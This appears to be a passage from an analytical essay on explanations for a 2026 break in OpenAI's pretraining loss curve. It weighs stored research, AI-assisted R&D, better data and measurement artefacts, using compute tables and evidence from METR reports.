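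The loss values fit this sequence. GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5, a model 14 months older, and at least two-thirds of the drop in loss since GPT-5.2 came after GPT-5.5. The first new model would have brought the loss back to a level OpenAI had already reached, much as the first Falcon 9 roughly matched the Saturn V, and the larger runs would have lowered it further.

Whether two years of stored progress is enough depends on how much compute it takes to lower the loss. The next table estimates the increase in compute needed to go from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to 0.80, using the two rates that earlier OpenAI models suggest. It then assumes that methods improved 1.9-fold a year, as in Patel and Han's experiment, or 3.5-fold over two years.

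| Fall in loss per tenfold compute | Increase in effective compute needed | Increase in actual compute, after two years of better methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8.8% (higher estimate, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4) | 10 times | 3 times |
| 3.7% (GPT-4 to GPT-4.5) | 250 times | 70 times |

At the higher rate, stored research and a moderately larger run would explain the whole fall. At the lower rate, OpenAI would have needed about 70 times as much compute as it used for GPT-4.5, which is hard to believe. So either its methods improved far more than the public ones did, or part of the fall comes from something else. Magic's fiftyfold advantage over a leading open model makes a large improvement in methods seem possible.

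*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the same mechanism as a future risk. If companies agreed to stop lowering the loss but continued research, they would accumulate unused methods. A company that later broke the limit could catch up quickly, perhaps almost to the original trend. In this model the fast growth is temporary, so a clear slowdown in 2027 would favour stored research over AI-driven acceleration. Voluntary delays could invalidate this test. In late November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI systems improving themselves.

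### AI that helps to do the research

The best evidence for this explanation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on confidential company data. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and judged that AI had probably caused much of the acceleration, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). But METR found no decisive evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and METR warns that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

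Tom Davidson, who studies AI-driven growth, argues that people who doubt AI's role in the acceleration still need to explain it. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he separates the amount of research work from the progress each unit of work produces. If AI did not add much work, progress must have become easier, for instance because RL was so productive. nostalgebraist, who favours RL as the cause, points out that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's similar acceleration in 2024, when agents were still too weak to have caused it.

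AI assistance can't easily explain why OpenAI's loss began to fall. The models released in early 2026 were pretrained months earlier, when AI systems contributed little to public pretraining research. Only four of the 77 speedrun records up to March 2026 credit an AI agent, and all four also credit a human. METR rated the ideas in those four records as shallow to moderate, though they did not differ much from recent human ones. One agent found a setting that the software had silently ignored for months.

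Later models may have benefited more. Even so, Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found that when models had to invent an alternative to a recent human-designed training method, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Inventing methods is a demanding test, though, and AI could speed up research considerably by writing code and running experiments.

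The size of the change is also hard to attribute mainly to AI. Doubling the pace of research might double the rate at which the loss falls, but that leaves a factor of about three and a half unexplained. If AI were the main cause, Anthropic's loss should also have a break at least as clear as OpenAI's, because its researchers have comparable AI systems. The milder change in Anthropic's curve fits better with a modest acceleration at both companies and OpenAI's return to pretraining after neglecting it.

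### Better data or a misleading measure

Patel and Han's result makes better data a serious candidate, since data brought more than three times the gain that models did. They also relay the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find many such improvements by trying different collections of text and testing the results. Companies also use text written by AI models, but Patel and Han did not test whether it can replace new human text. If it can't, progress from better data will eventually slow down.

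Better data is hard to distinguish from the artefact Toby Ord suspects, because training on more code would lower a loss measured only on code. Magic fits separate curves for 167 subject areas, including some it deliberately neglects, such as local news. If OpenAI published losses for even a few subjects, readers could see whether the fall in 2026 was general. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve's shape is an artefact but considers it possible.

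### Why task scores show no matching break

The main evidence for an artefact is that task scores show no break. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the capability score rose by 10 points. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year in 2026 would have added roughly 56 points a year, whereas the best models normally gain about 17 a year. The estimate of 56 is too high because some of the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 came from better post-training, but correcting for that would probably not close the gap.

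METR's hypothesis of 5 December 2026, by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, relies on differences in how well models use many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem and correct mistakes. It could hold even if the loss data are correct. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index let models use output tokens flexibly, so a model can score higher by predicting better or by using its tokens better. The researchers think the balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. An example with invented numbers shows how this could hide a break.

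| Period | Yearly points from better prediction | Yearly points from better use of output tokens | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2026 | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 2026 | 14 | 2 | 16 |

Progress from pretraining becomes seven times as fast, but the total rate doesn't change. This is easier to explain if a company has limited researchers and chips and moves some of them from RL back to pretraining, because progress from RL then slows as progress from pretraining speeds up. If the two were unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence. The slowdown also need not offset the speedup exactly, because a recent, modest change in the total could easily go unnoticed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which spans about five months of normal progress.

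Even the date of the earlier acceleration is uncertain. Epoch AI dates it to April 2024 using its own index, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, while METR's time-horizon data suggest October. Break dates in such data can evidently be off by several months.

Researchers could test this directly by giving the models from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 the same tasks twice, once without written reasoning and once without a limit on it. If the METR researchers are right, scores without reasoning should show a break in early 2026, while scores with reasoning should continue on their old trend. If neither set of scores shows a break, the loss on OpenAI's private code would look much less like a measure of general progress.
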